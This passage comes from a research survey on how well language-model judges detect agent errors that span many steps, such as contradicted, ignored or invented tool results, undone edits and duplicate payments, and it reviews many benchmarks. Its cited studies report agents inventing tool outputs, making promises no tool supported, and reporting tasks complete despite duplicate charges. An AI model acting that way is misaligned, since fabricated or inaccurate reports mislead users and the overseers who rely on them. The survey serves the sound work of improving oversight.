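The update may not mention the old value. *STALE* (2026) tests whether models notice when a new observation makes an earlier one obsolete without explicitly referring to it. Earlier memory benchmarks rarely checked this. In the shop, a tool might report at step 30 that the hosting company has moved the account to a plan with nightly copies of every database. A judge searching for later changes to the "backup" setting could miss that report.

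### The backup case and three variants

Small changes at step 30 can reverse the verdict on the deletion or move the evidence for it.

| What happens at step 30 | Latest valid result at step 44 | Is the deletion an error? | Evidence span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about backups | Step 12: backups off | Yes | 32 |
| Agent turns backups on, and the tool reports a finished copy | Step 30: a copy exists | No | None |
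| Agent tries to turn backups on, and the tool returns a permission error | Step 12: backups off | Yes | 32 |
| Agent turns backups on, and the tool schedules the first copy for midnight | Step 30: no copy before midnight | Yes, if it is still afternoon | 14 |

A judge that relies only on step 12 flags all four runs and raises a false alarm on the second. If a test used the second run as the clean parent of the first, this judge would flag both and get a paired discrimination of zero. A judge that looks only for a command turning backups on correctly passes the second run but wrongly passes the third and fourth, where the agent issued the command and still had no backup. A checker that keeps a table of current values can avoid both mistakes, provided it updates the table from the tool's replies and not from the agent's commands.

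In the original case, "backups are off" describes the current setting. Someone may have copied the shop's data before turning backups off, in which case the data would survive the deletion. The agent would still have acted without grounds, because no tool result mentions such a copy. A judge should therefore report that nothing in the transcript supports the agent's belief that a backup existed, which is easier to defend than a claim that there was no backup.

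### Contradicting, ignoring, inventing and relying on expired results

An agent can misuse tool results in four ways, and they require different evidence.

| What the agent does | Example at step 44 | What shows it | Is distant evidence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a result | Writes that backups are on | The report at step 12 and the statement at step 44 | Yes, if the result is far back |
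| Ignores a result | Deletes the database without mentioning backups | Steps 12 and 44, and a reason why deletion requires a backup | Yes, if the result is far back |
| Invents a result | Writes that a test restore succeeded, though no tool ran one | All earlier steps, none of which contains a test restore | Usually |
| Relies on an expired result | Deletes the database because a tool found no orders waiting at step 15, two hours earlier | Steps 15 and 44, the clock times, and how quickly orders arrive | Only if many steps separate the result from its use |

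Ignored results are harder to prove than contradicted ones because the agent makes no claim that a judge can compare with the record. The judge has to know that the result should have changed the agent's action. For a deletion without a backup this is common sense, but in medicine or accounting it may take expert knowledge.

To show that an agent invented a result, a judge has to confirm that the result doesn't appear in any step the agent could be referring to. If the agent claims at step 44 that a test restore succeeded "earlier", the judge has to check all 43 preceding steps, but only one if the agent claims to be quoting the output directly above. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists reports of invented results from software in use, including a model that wrote its own tool response and another that claimed to have data without calling the tool.

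Published papers categorize these errors differently. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) separates actions that conflict with the interaction history from actions that misrepresent or disregard what the agent observes in its environment at the current step. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, separates misreading a correct tool output from losing consistency with information established earlier. Both roughly separate errors about distant evidence from errors about nearby evidence. *Agent-Diff* (2026), which tests agents on business software, instead separates forgetting existing state from inventing outcomes or actions, so either category can include errors that span many steps or only a few.

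Whether a tool result has expired can depend on how much time has passed, and the number of steps is a poor measure of that. An agent can take 30 steps in two minutes, or wait overnight between two adjacent steps. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether agents know when to call a tool again. It used 1,864 conversations, each in three versions that differed only in how much time passed before the user's last question. Human annotators decided whether the agent should repeat the call or answer from the old result. Guessing would score 50%, and none of the 18 models scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message.

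The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models treat the number of turns as a sign of age. A judge that did the same would treat a two-minute-old result as outdated because it lies 30 steps back. The experiment varied elapsed time and tested agents, so it does not show how well judges recognise expired results.

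Agents can also keep relying on old results after the environment has visibly changed. *STT-Arena* (2026) describes this as a dominant failure in its tests, with agents repeatedly trying a route that had become blocked. A judge can catch most of these cases from nearby steps, since every retry produces another failure.

### A test on health records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether judges notice contradicted tool results. The study inserts single errors into the work of agents that look up lab results and order treatment in a simulated health-record system. The tasks come from MedAgentBench, which has 300 physician-written tasks and 100 de-identified patient profiles, and Ghafouri added 15 more tasks to get more medication orders. An agent has at most eight rounds per task, and in each round it can look something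 up, submit an order or finish.

Two open-weight agents attempted every task twice, for a total of 1,260 runs. A run could serve as a clean original for copying only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker, which tested, for example, whether the agent looked up the required lab result before ordering. Ghafouri selected 137 agent runs and filled gaps with 56 scripted ones, then made 416 copies with one error each. When an error changed a lookup, the system ran the altered lookup to get a real response. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields.

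Four of the eight error types concern the relation between the agent's conduct and the record:

- The agent acts against a lab result, for example by ordering a supplement when the patient's level is above the threshold for treatment.
- It cites a value that differs from the one the tool returned.
- It places an order without the lab check that should come first.
- It reports an order that it never submitted.

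The other four are the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, the wrong unit and the wrong medical code. In the terms used above, the first type is an ignored result, the second is a contradicted result and the last is an invented result. The skipped check leaves the agent with no result. None of the eight is an expired result.

Six open-weight judges with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters read the correct and faulty runs separately, and Ghafouri varied what they could see. The table shows the judges' average paired discrimination when instructed to check each step.

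| What the judge saw | Errors that leave the final answer unchanged | Errors that change the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the tool results | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Showing judges the tool results helped most with misreported values, where it raised discrimination by 0.64, because without them a judge had nothing to compare the agent's figure with. It also cut false alarms on correct runs from 39% to 7%.

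The agent's reasoning did not help overall. It lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18, to 0.45, perhaps because a fluent explanation made the wrong figure more believable. The next table shows how often the judges caught the four record-related errors when they saw everything.

| Inserted error | Faulty runs | Average judge | Majority of six judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
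| Acts against a lab result | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Misreports a value | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| Skips a required lab check | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Reports an order it never submitted | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |

On average, the judges caught 93% to 99% of the other four types. The catch rate for skipped checks overstates their accuracy. Their paired discrimination on that type was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching clean parents. The rule-based checker's perfect scores need similar caution, because Ghafouri used it to select the clean parents, so it could not raise a false alarm on any of them.

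Judges had trouble flagging misreported values even when they had the correct figure. In nine of 40 reviewed verdicts that wrongly called a run safe, the judge noted in its explanation that the value contradicted the record but did not treat the conflict as a reason to flag the run. A wrong safe verdict therefore does not prove that the judge failed to connect two steps. Majority voting made detection of these errors worse, since most of the judges tended to miss the same runs.

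Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B were the best single judges, with a discrimination of 0.81 over all error types. Combining all six judges raised this only to about 0.85. MedGemma 27B, a medically trained version of Gemma 3, scored 0.73 and missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. A majority of judges together with the rule-based checker caught 97% of the faulty runs. If 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, and the rest would be false alarms.

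The study varied whether judges saw the evidence, but not the distance between pieces of evidence. With at most eight rounds, no evidence span can exceed seven steps. The simulated system also acknowledges orders without saving them, so an agent's actions never change what a later lookup returns. The study therefore has no case like the run in which the agent turns backups on at step 30, and a judge that trusted the first relevant lookup would seldom be wrong as a result. The results are best read as measuring how judges handle contradictions when the evidence is close by and up to date.

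Even then, the difficulty depends on the kind of comparison. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), whose paired design Ghafouri adopted, a 14-billion-parameter judge caught every refund that differed from the authorised amount in short customer-support runs. Comparing two sums of money is easier than deciding whether a lab value justifies a treatment.

Errors seem harder to locate in longer runs, though the evidence concerns the length of the run, not the distance between a tool result and the step that contradicts it. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the step responsible for a wrong answer. GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and in 23.9% of runs with eleven or more. For the benchmark's "tool-use" errors, five proprietary models averaged 11.6% accuracy at finding the step, but that category covers missing, unnecessary and badly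 specified calls, so the figure is weak evidence of how well models detect contradicted results.

### How a wrong tool result spreads

An agent can also faithfully follow a tool result that answers the wrong query. *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026) introduces *AgentProp-Bench*, which deliberately creates this situation by replacing one important parameter before the agent's first tool call runs. For example, a weather query for London might become one for Manchester. The tool then returns a correct report for the wrong city, and the agent either notices the mismatch or builds on it.

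The experiment covered nine models. In the 158 runs where the altered call had a visible effect, three language-model judges voting together marked 123 final answers wrong, or 78%. The judges were stricter than people, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 62%, with individual models between 46% and 73%.

These figures overstate the damage the altered parameter caused, because many answers were wrong without it. The same judges marked GPT-4o-mini's answers wrong in 75.6% of ordinary runs and 83.8% of runs with an altered parameter, a difference of about 8 percentage points. For o3-mini, the difference was about 12 points. The 62% is the chance of a wrong answer after the alteration, and most of those answers might have been wrong anyway.

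To check the judges, one of the researchers labelled 100 final answers by hand. Cohen's kappa between the panel's majority vote and these labels was 0.43, which is moderate agreement. A simple text match did barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.05. The panel accepted 25% of the answers, while the researcher accepted 38%. GPT-4o-mini alone reached a kappa of 0.57, but with only 100 labels, its difference from the panel could be due to chance.

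These judges compared a final answer with a reference answer and did not look for contradictions in the transcript. Their reliability is therefore weak evidence of whether a judge would notice that the agent asked about London and received results for Manchester. The study also did not vary distance. The alteration always came before the first call, the tasks took one to three calls, and the study leaves how errors spread across conversation turns to future work.

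### Errors that begin in an earlier session

Some agents save notes between sessions, and a wrong note can make a later run look consistent. Suppose the shop's agent finds on Monday that backups are off, but its memory software saves "backup settings reviewed". On Tuesday, in a new session, the agent reads the note, wrongly concludes that backups are on, and deletes the database. A judge that sees only Tuesday's transcript will find no tool result that the agent contradicted. The evidence is in Monday's transcript and in the operation that wrote the note.

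In *MEMTRACE*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied how to trace such errors. They recorded every operation in four memory systems and collected 160 wrong answers to questions about earlier conversations, 40 from each system. The software could fail to save a fact, damage or delete it later, or fail to retrieve it. The final model could also misuse a correctly retrieved fact. In one case, the software had saved that a user bought a tennis racket at a sports store downtown. A later update kept the racket but dropped the store, so the system could no longer answer where the user bought the racket.

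Three annotators labelled each case, and disagreement between pairs of them ranged from 3% to 46% before they discussed the difficult cases. Deng and colleagues then gave language models the question, the correct answer and the log, and prompted them to identify the earliest operation that caused the failure. GPT-5.4 identified the right operation in 18.75% of cases when it received the whole log at once, 38% when it followed recorded links between operations, and 46% when it searched the log.

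The gap was largest for Mem0, a memory system in which errors more often begin when the system saves or updates facts. GPT-5.4 found 5% of Mem0's faulty operations when given the whole log at once, 59% when it followed links, and 55% when it searched. In a simpler system that stores raw messages and retrieves them later, errors arise near the end, and GPT-5.4 found 52.5% of the faulty operations when given the whole log at once.

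The experiment cannot show that distance caused this, although it looks that way. Deng and colleagues did not vary the number of steps or sessions between an error and the wrong answer. The logs run to more than a million tokens, and the single-piece version kept only the latest 600,000, so the model probably never received the faulty operation for many early errors. Most of the facts also came from conversations, not tool results. They also told the models that each answer was wrong, so the figures measure how well a model traces a known failure to its source. A judge reading a run would first have to suspect that something had gone wrong earlier.

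## Repeated actions that undo earlier work

At step 39 of the invented run, the agent restores a configuration file from a template and overwrites the time-zone correction it made at step 18. This is a mistake because the correction was right and the agent still needed it, even though restoring the file breaks no rule and contradicts no tool result.

### When an action undoes work

Undone work is an action that removes or overwrites a result the task still needs. Let $q_t = 1$ if a result that the agent produced earlier still exists after step $t$, and $q_t = 0$ if it doesn't. The agent undoes work at step $j$ if

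$$q_{j-1} = 1, \quad q_j = 0, \quad \text{and the task still needs the result at step } j.$$

In the shop example, the result is the correct time zone and $j = 39$. Orders still need the right hour, so the restoration undoes work. If the user had decided at step 30 to drop times from orders, the task would no longer need the correction, so losing it would do no harm.

Each step looks sensible on its own. The correction fixes a wrong setting, and many engineers confused about a file would restore a known version. A judge reading only step 39 might even credit the agent with caution.

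The evidence span of 21 steps assumes that the tool prints the restored file at step 39. If the tool only reports success, and the agent last displayed the template at step 5, the judge needs steps 5, 18 and 39, and the span grows to 34. The judge also has to read the rest of the trajectory, because the agent might correct the time zone again at step 41. The error would then have lasted two steps and harmed only orders that arrived between them. Whoever designs the test decides whether a repaired loss counts as an error.

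### Repeats, retries, rollbacks and loops

Several kinds of behaviour resemble undone work in a transcript but leave the needed result in place.

| Behaviour | Example in the shop | Why it is not undone work |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless repeat | At step 39, the agent sets the correct time zone a second time | The file stays the same |
| Justified retry | The edit at step 18 fails because the file is locked, and the agent tries again | The failed attempt left no result to lose |
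| Deliberate rollback | The agent restores the template at step 39 and re-enters the time zone in the same step | The task keeps what it needs |
| Wasteful loop | The agent opens the file ten times between steps 30 and 39 and changes nothing | The agent loses time but no results |

*RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real developer sessions, includes an example of a justified retry. GPT-5.5 tried to replace a passage of code, but the text it supplied did not match the file. The model then reread the file, made the edit and ran the tests, which all passed. A judge that penalised every repeated edit would count this recovery as an error.

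Rollbacks are harder to judge because a deliberate rollback can remove more than the agent intended, as step 39 did. A judge therefore can't rely on the agent's stated purpose, and has to list what the rollback removed and check whether the task still needed any of it.

Agents stuck in a loop can also undo their earlier work. Zhao and colleagues found that 82% of failed recoveries in their command-line runs continued without real progress, with agents repeatedly applying plausible repairs to the wrong cause. Most of this is wasted effort, but any such repair could overwrite something that worked.

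### Idempotence and duplicate actions

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, so that $f(f(x)) = f(x)$. Setting a time zone to Paris is idempotent, but sending 50 dollars is not, because each payment lowers the balance $b$ again. One payment leaves $p(b) = b - 50$, and two leave $p(p(b)) = b - 100$. A judge can usually ignore an immediate repeat of an idempotent action, but should look closely at a second payment, email or order.

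This protection fails when something happens between the two actions. Suppose the shop's agent first created the configuration file from the same template at step 10. Let $T$ stand for restoring the template, which replaces the whole file, and $F$ for the time-zone fix. Restoring is idempotent, since $T(T(x)) = T(x)$. But the agent restores, fixes and restores again:

$$T(F(T(x))) = T(x) \neq F(T(x)).$$

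The second restoration repeats an idempotent action, but it still undoes the fix. A judge that ignores repeats of idempotent actions would pass this run.

A repeated payment differs from undone work because the first payment stays in place and the second is unwanted. The judge's task is similar, though, because each payment can look correct on its own.

Whether a retry was justified depends on what the agent could know. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied such failures in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. In some runs, the service completed the request but the confirmation never arrived. The six strongest models, told to do everything exactly once, duplicated the action in only 0.5% of these runs because they checked for it before retrying. In other runs, the request was still in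 transit and took effect 90 seconds later, so the same check often found nothing, and the models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

Duplicate payments caused by delayed requests are hard for a judge to detect. After a payment request times out, an agent may look for the charge, find none and send the request again. This is reasonable, but the customer pays twice if the first request later goes through. Up to the retry, the transcript is identical to one in which the first payment failed, so a judge can prove the duplicate only if a later tool result shows both charges.

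A detector can often check whether the agent used a safeguard. An idempotency key is a label that the agent attaches to a request, and the service carries out requests with the same label only once. When Li let every action that needed a key accept one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In their study of agent dependability, Wang and colleagues warn that agents write each request afresh, so a key computed from the original request may not match the retry. Li's agents rarely had this problem. In the runs with delayed requests, 432 retries reused the original key and caused no duplicates, and the two retries that changed the key both caused duplicates. Agents more often left the key off the first attempt. This happened before 56 retries, 68% of which led to duplicates.

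Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so their final reports are poor evidence of whether a run contained one. Li counted a double charge even if the agent later refunded it. A program graded every run against a record of what the services had done, so the study doesn't show whether a language-model judge would have noticed the duplicates.

### What restoring an agent can and cannot repair

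Recovery software can also create duplicates when it restarts a failed agent from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's state. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at step 50, and the shop's agent emails customers at step 52 and crashes at step 53. The restored agent has no memory of the email and sends it again. If the log keeps only the resumed run, a judge sees one email and misses the duplicate.

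Wang and colleagues cite two other papers for the claim that restored agents can repeat completed actions, including payments. They did not measure this themselves. In 92 of their 95 failed runs, no action affected a shared or outside system.

Their data concern whether restoring an agent would have repaired its failure. The runs came from six multi-agent systems and include 88 from Who&When and seven from MAD, another public collection of transcripts. Claude, which annotated the runs, also recorded which later steps reused each fault. In the Who&When runs, the median fault began 18% of the way through, and the median distance from a fault to its final symptom was 67% of the run.

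Claude judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, it judged that the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Claude based these judgments on the transcripts, and nobody restarted the agents to check them. Checkpointing also relies on something else to detect the error. Claude listed it in only one run among the controls that would have detected the fault and been able to act on it.

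The agent that waited for Alex Turner had renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" before sending its message, and it never changed the name back. Restoring the agent's memory would leave the account renamed.

Repeated steps appeared in 33 of the 95 runs and often resulted from an earlier fault. Agents or their harnesses responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the faulty state. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. A judge that reports only the repetition would miss its cause.

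### Coding agents that destroy their own correct edits

Coding runs offer the clearest evidence of undone work because researchers can compare each edit with a known working fix. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified 914 failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with human-written reference fixes. In each of these attempts, the agent edited the right functions but still produced a wrong result.

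In 97 of these (10.6%), the agent overwrote or corrupted an earlier edit that overlapped with the reference fix by more than half of its tokens. In another 266 (29.1%), the agent edited the relevant file at least three times and kept none of the edits. Kim and colleagues group both under "coherence collapse", but only the first group closely resembles undone work. There is no evidence that any discarded edit in the second group was correct, so those runs may be wasteful loops.

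Even the 97 cases are uncertain, because an edit can share half its tokens with a correct fix and still fail. The edit matched the reference exactly or nearly in 30 cases, five of them exact. When Kim and colleagues resubmitted those five edits, all passed the full tests. The proven rate is therefore five in 914, or about 0.5%, although the true rate is probably higher.

The five recoveries relied on the reference fix to identify which version to keep, but a developer with a new problem doesn't have one. Kim and colleagues tried using agreement among parallel attempts instead. This raised GPT-5's success rate by 3.0 percentage points, but the increase could be due to chance ($p = 0.08$).

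A deletion can also mean that the earlier addition was unnecessary. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked five models to keep refactoring 60 Java programs for ten turns, tidying the code without changing what it did. Most of the improvement came in the first turn. They counted the classes and methods that the agent added and later deleted and, separately, those that disappeared and came back. They treat a deleted addition as evidence that the program never needed it, whereas Kim and colleagues treat the loss of a correct edit as damage. An addition followed by a deletion could be either, so a judge has to know what the task needed.

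A detector also has to recognise when code has only been renamed. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent renames a method from "sum" to "total". A detector that compares only names reports a deletion, although the method still exists.

Both studies detect these patterns with programs. *SWE-Touch* (2026) includes a prompt for judging a related question, whether a user's edit survived in the final code or the agent removed or replaced it. That prompt specifies which earlier edit to compare with the result, whereas the shop's transcript does not indicate to a judge that step 18 will matter at step 39.

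### What judges catch and what they wrongly flag

There seems to be no published rate at which language-model judges catch undone work. The closest evidence concerns unnecessary actions, loops and side effects.

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on 100 household episodes containing 1,408 actions. People controlled the simulated robots, so the mistakes were human. The judges read each action sequence and flagged actions to remove or missing steps. On a first reading, they caught 68% to 80% of the errors, and 85% to 100% of their flags were correct. They noticed when someone switched off a microwave before switching it on, or picked up a remote control during a cooking task.

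The judges missed inefficiencies in which someone picked up an object early and used it much later. They also flagged actions that were necessary. In a task to set a dinner table, someone picked up a plate, placed it on the table, then did the same with a second plate. A judge flagged the second pick-up for removal, but removing it would have left the table one plate short.

Hariharan and colleagues suggest that judges may struggle with long-range dependencies, but their examples support this only weakly. The episodes averaged 14 actions, the plate example spans four, and they report no error rate for either pattern. The log also labels both plates "Plate", so a judge reading those four lines can't tell whether the person moved one plate twice or placed two. Separate identifiers might have prevented the false alarm.

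*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives rates for loops and side effects in web agents' runs. Experts labelled 1,302 runs, marking a repetition cycle if the agent looped through actions without progress, and a side effect if it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended consequences, such as buying products the user didn't ask for.

The table gives results for two judges on the 1,106 test runs. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, recall is the share of real cases that the judge flagged, and F1 combines the two. The last row shows what a judge would score by flagging every run, calculated from the published percentages, which imply 584 runs with repetition and 72 with side effects.

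| Judge | Repetition: precision | Repetition: recall | Repetition: F1 | Side effects: precision | Side effects: recall | Side effects: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with final screenshot | 82.0% | 94.5% | 87.8% | 14.1% | 44.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o, with text of final page | 80.4% | 96.9% | 87.9% | 7.7% | 91.7% | 14.2% |
| Flagging every run | 53% | 100% | 69% | 6.5% | 100% | 12% |

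Both judges were good at detecting repetition. Claude's F1 of 21.4% on side effects was the best of any judge tested. GPT-4o caught 66 of the 72 cases, but it flagged more than three quarters of all runs and scored only slightly better than a judge that flags every run.

Side effects were rare, which makes high precision difficult. The judges also saw the agent's actions and reasoning at every step, but not the intermediate pages. They could see a loop in the list of actions, but the consequences of an unnecessary click may have appeared only on a page they weren't shown. The gap between the two scores therefore can't be attributed to distance. Lù and colleagues report 89.3% agreement between annotators on whether runs succeeded, but give no such figure for repetition or side effects.

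Neither label describes undone work. The shop's agent restores the template once, so its run contains no loop, and an annotator would more likely mark the lost time zone as a side effect. These judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a high score for detecting repetition wouldn't be evidence that a judge would notice the lost fix.

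## How to compare long-range violations with local mistakes fairly

A judge that flags most runs will catch most errors, as GPT-4o did with side effects in web agents' runs. This can distort a comparison between long-range violations and local mistakes, because a judge that is more likely to flag long or complicated runs will flag many runs that contain long-range violations, whether or not it detects the violations.

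### Why recall misleads

Testers can compute paired discrimination from a judge's overall rates or by counting pairs. For $n$ pairs, let $b_{10}$ be the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and $b_{01}$ the number in which it flags only the parent. Then

$$\Delta = \text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate on the parents} = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}.$$

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags everything, nothing, or runs at random scores about 0. Suppose a judge reads 100 long-range violations and 100 local mistakes, along with their parents:

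| Kind of error | Faulty runs flagged | Clean parents flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range violation | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Local mistake | 85% | 5% | 0.80 |

The judge's discrimination on long-range violations is a quarter of what it achieves on local mistakes. Recall alone understates this gap (60% for long-range violations against 85% for local mistakes) because it doesn't count false alarms. The judge flagged 40 of the same 100 runs when they contained no violation.

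Over 100 pairs, a steady judge can score 0.20 by flagging only the faulty run in 20 pairs and never flagging only the parent. An erratic judge can get the same score by flagging only the faulty run in 60 pairs and only the parent in the other 40. The 95% margin of error is about 0.08 for the steady judge and 0.19 for the erratic one, so testers should report both counts.

Flagging parents also limits a judge's paired discrimination score, so a judge that flags 40% of them can't score above 0.60, even if it catches every violation. In the example, the two kinds of error come from different parents, and the judge may flag one group more often for reasons unrelated to distance. A fair comparison therefore inserts both kinds of error into the same parents.

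### The trajectory-judge experiment

Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* study shows how much recall can differ from detection. It simulates a support desk that handles refund requests with seven tools. A script produces correct six-step runs: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays the authorised refund or escalates the case, and replies. Mohammadi made each faulty run by changing one step and rerunning the altered calls, so every tool result came from the simulator. There are 400 runs, 100 correct and 50 with each of six faults.

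Five judges evaluated the runs. The first was a program that applies fixed rules. The next two used Qwen 2.5 14B. One was given only the request and the agent's reply, and the other was given every step and told to check each one. The fourth used Llama 3.1 8B with the same step-checking instructions, and the fifth took a majority vote over three verdicts from the step-checking Qwen model. The table compares the two Qwen judges that each gave a single verdict.

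| Inserted fault | Reply only: recall | Reply only: discrimination | Checks each step: recall | Checks each step: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Pays a refund without checking eligibility | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
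| Stops before resolving the request | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

In the first four rows, the faulty run has the same reply as its clean parent, so the reply-only judge could not tell them apart. Its recall still ranged from 34% to 76%. Its flags depended on the type of request. It flagged 23 of the 34 correct runs that ended in a refund, 10 of the 16 in which the customer already had one, and none of the other 50. Recall was highest for the two faults that involve paying a refund because Mohammadi could insert them only into runs where the customer was due one. When he repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on all four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and discrimination stayed at zero.

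The step-checking judge caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. Because the test included only 100 correct runs, the judge's actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an operator's runs were faulty, about 40% of the judge's flags would be false alarms.

The model needed to see the steps, but its instructions also mattered. In another experiment, Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply. Discrimination on the same four faults was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when the model had to check each step. A test that compares judges on near and distant evidence should therefore use the same instructions throughout.

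Llama 3.1 flagged 397 of the 400 runs, for a recall of 99% and a discrimination of −0.01. Majority voting tripled the cost of judging without a measurable benefit.

The step-checking judge rarely caught invented promises. Of the four that Mohammadi used, the judge flagged an apology voucher all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs. In one run, the agent told the customer, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge reviewed all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the promise in its explanation and accepted it.

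Of the six faults, the invented promise is the closest to a long-range violation, because proving it requires checking the whole run. But it is also the only fault that adds a false sentence to an otherwise correct reply, so the low score could reflect careless reading of replies rather than distance.

Mohammadi's experiment is good evidence about how to score judges, but it provides almost none about the effect of distance. Each run has six steps, so no evidence span can exceed five, and Mohammadi did not vary the span. The excessive refund, for instance, always comes one step after the eligibility check that contradicts it. Both language models were also small enough to run on one workstation, and larger ones may do better.

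### Varying only the distance

Testing the effect of distance requires one violation whose two pieces of evidence can be moved closer together or farther apart. For example, in a 60-step version of the shop run, 48 steps are unrelated chores, such as resizing product photos. The tester keeps the email rule and the forbidden email word for word and moves only the chores.

| Layout | Step with the rule | Step with the email | Where the chores are | Evidence span |
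|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, early | 5 | 7 | After the email | 2 |
| Near, late | 53 | 55 | Before the rule | 2 |
| Far | 5 | 55 | Between the two | 50 |

The far layout puts the rule in the same place as the early layout and the email in the same place as the late layout. If a judge does well on both near layouts but badly on the far one, the position of the rule or the email alone can't explain the drop. Controlling for position matters because its effect changes with input length. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that models handle information in the middle of the input worst until the input fills about half of their context window. Close to the limit, they do better the nearer the information is to the end.

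Tian, Li and colleagues used a similar approach to test retrieval in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024). They kept inputs at about 32,000 tokens and placed ten relevant items at 16 levels of spacing, from adjacent to evenly distributed. On tasks such as finding entries in a table, performance fell sharply as the items first moved apart, then more slowly. To control for position, they randomised where the first item appeared, but this can't work at the widest spacing, where the items span the whole input. The models also date from 2024, and finding items is easier than judging an agent.

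Tian and colleagues could shuffle table entries freely, whereas an agent's steps often depend on earlier results. The chores in the shop run have to be self-contained, and none of them may approve the email or change the rule. The full design has five controls:

| Control | Confound it removes |
|---|---|
| The same rule, email and severity in every layout | Some violations are easier to recognise at any distance |
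| The same total length | Longer inputs can lower accuracy even when the evidence is close together |
| Near layouts at both ends of the run | A judge may read some parts of a transcript better than others |
| A clean parent for every layout | Some arrangements of steps may make a judge more suspicious |
| A version that restates the rule beside the email | A judge may have the rule at hand and still not recognise the breach |

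The total length has to stay constant because length causes errors on its own. If a tester widened the gap by adding steps, a lower score could be due to the extra length. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) extended 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant text. Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat the evidence exactly for 970 of them, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Its accuracy fell by up to 20% even when they used blank space as padding and put the evidence directly before the question. GPT-4o lost less, at most 8.5 percentage points on any task with blank padding.

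Severity is also easy to change by accident. Comparing a long-range violation that sends a mass email with a local mistyped flag would confound distance with severity, so this design uses the near layouts as the local mistakes. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, planted contradictions in sets of documents and varied both the distance between the documents and the importance of the contradicted statement. Two people checked a sample and recognised a contradiction in only 17 of the 40 cases that needed three documents. Testers should likewise have people confirm that each inserted violation is real.

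The clean parent of each layout has the same steps in the same order, except that the agent sends its draft to the user instead of the customers. The tester also has to check what happens after the violation. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that, after the same inserted fault, later tool calls may expose the error in one run but not in another. If the shop's user complains at step 57 that nobody approved the email, the span in the far layout falls from 50 to 2.

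For the restated version, the tester leaves the far layout unchanged but adds a note at step 55, next to the email, repeating the rule for the judge. Suppose the judge scores 0.80 on the near layouts and 0.45 on the far one. If the note brings the score back to about 0.80, the judge can recognise the breach but has trouble connecting the two steps. If the score stays at 0.45, the cause lies elsewhere. The note also draws the judge's attention to this rule, so the clean parent needs the same note, preferably with a few other rules that the agent followed. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) gives its judge only the constraint and the single response to check. This removes both distance and length, so it can't separate their effects, but it measures how well a judge does when it doesn't have to search the trajectory.

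In any such design, a longer gap also gives the judge more steps to check for a change to the rule, so the test measures the combined effect of distance and this extra checking.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

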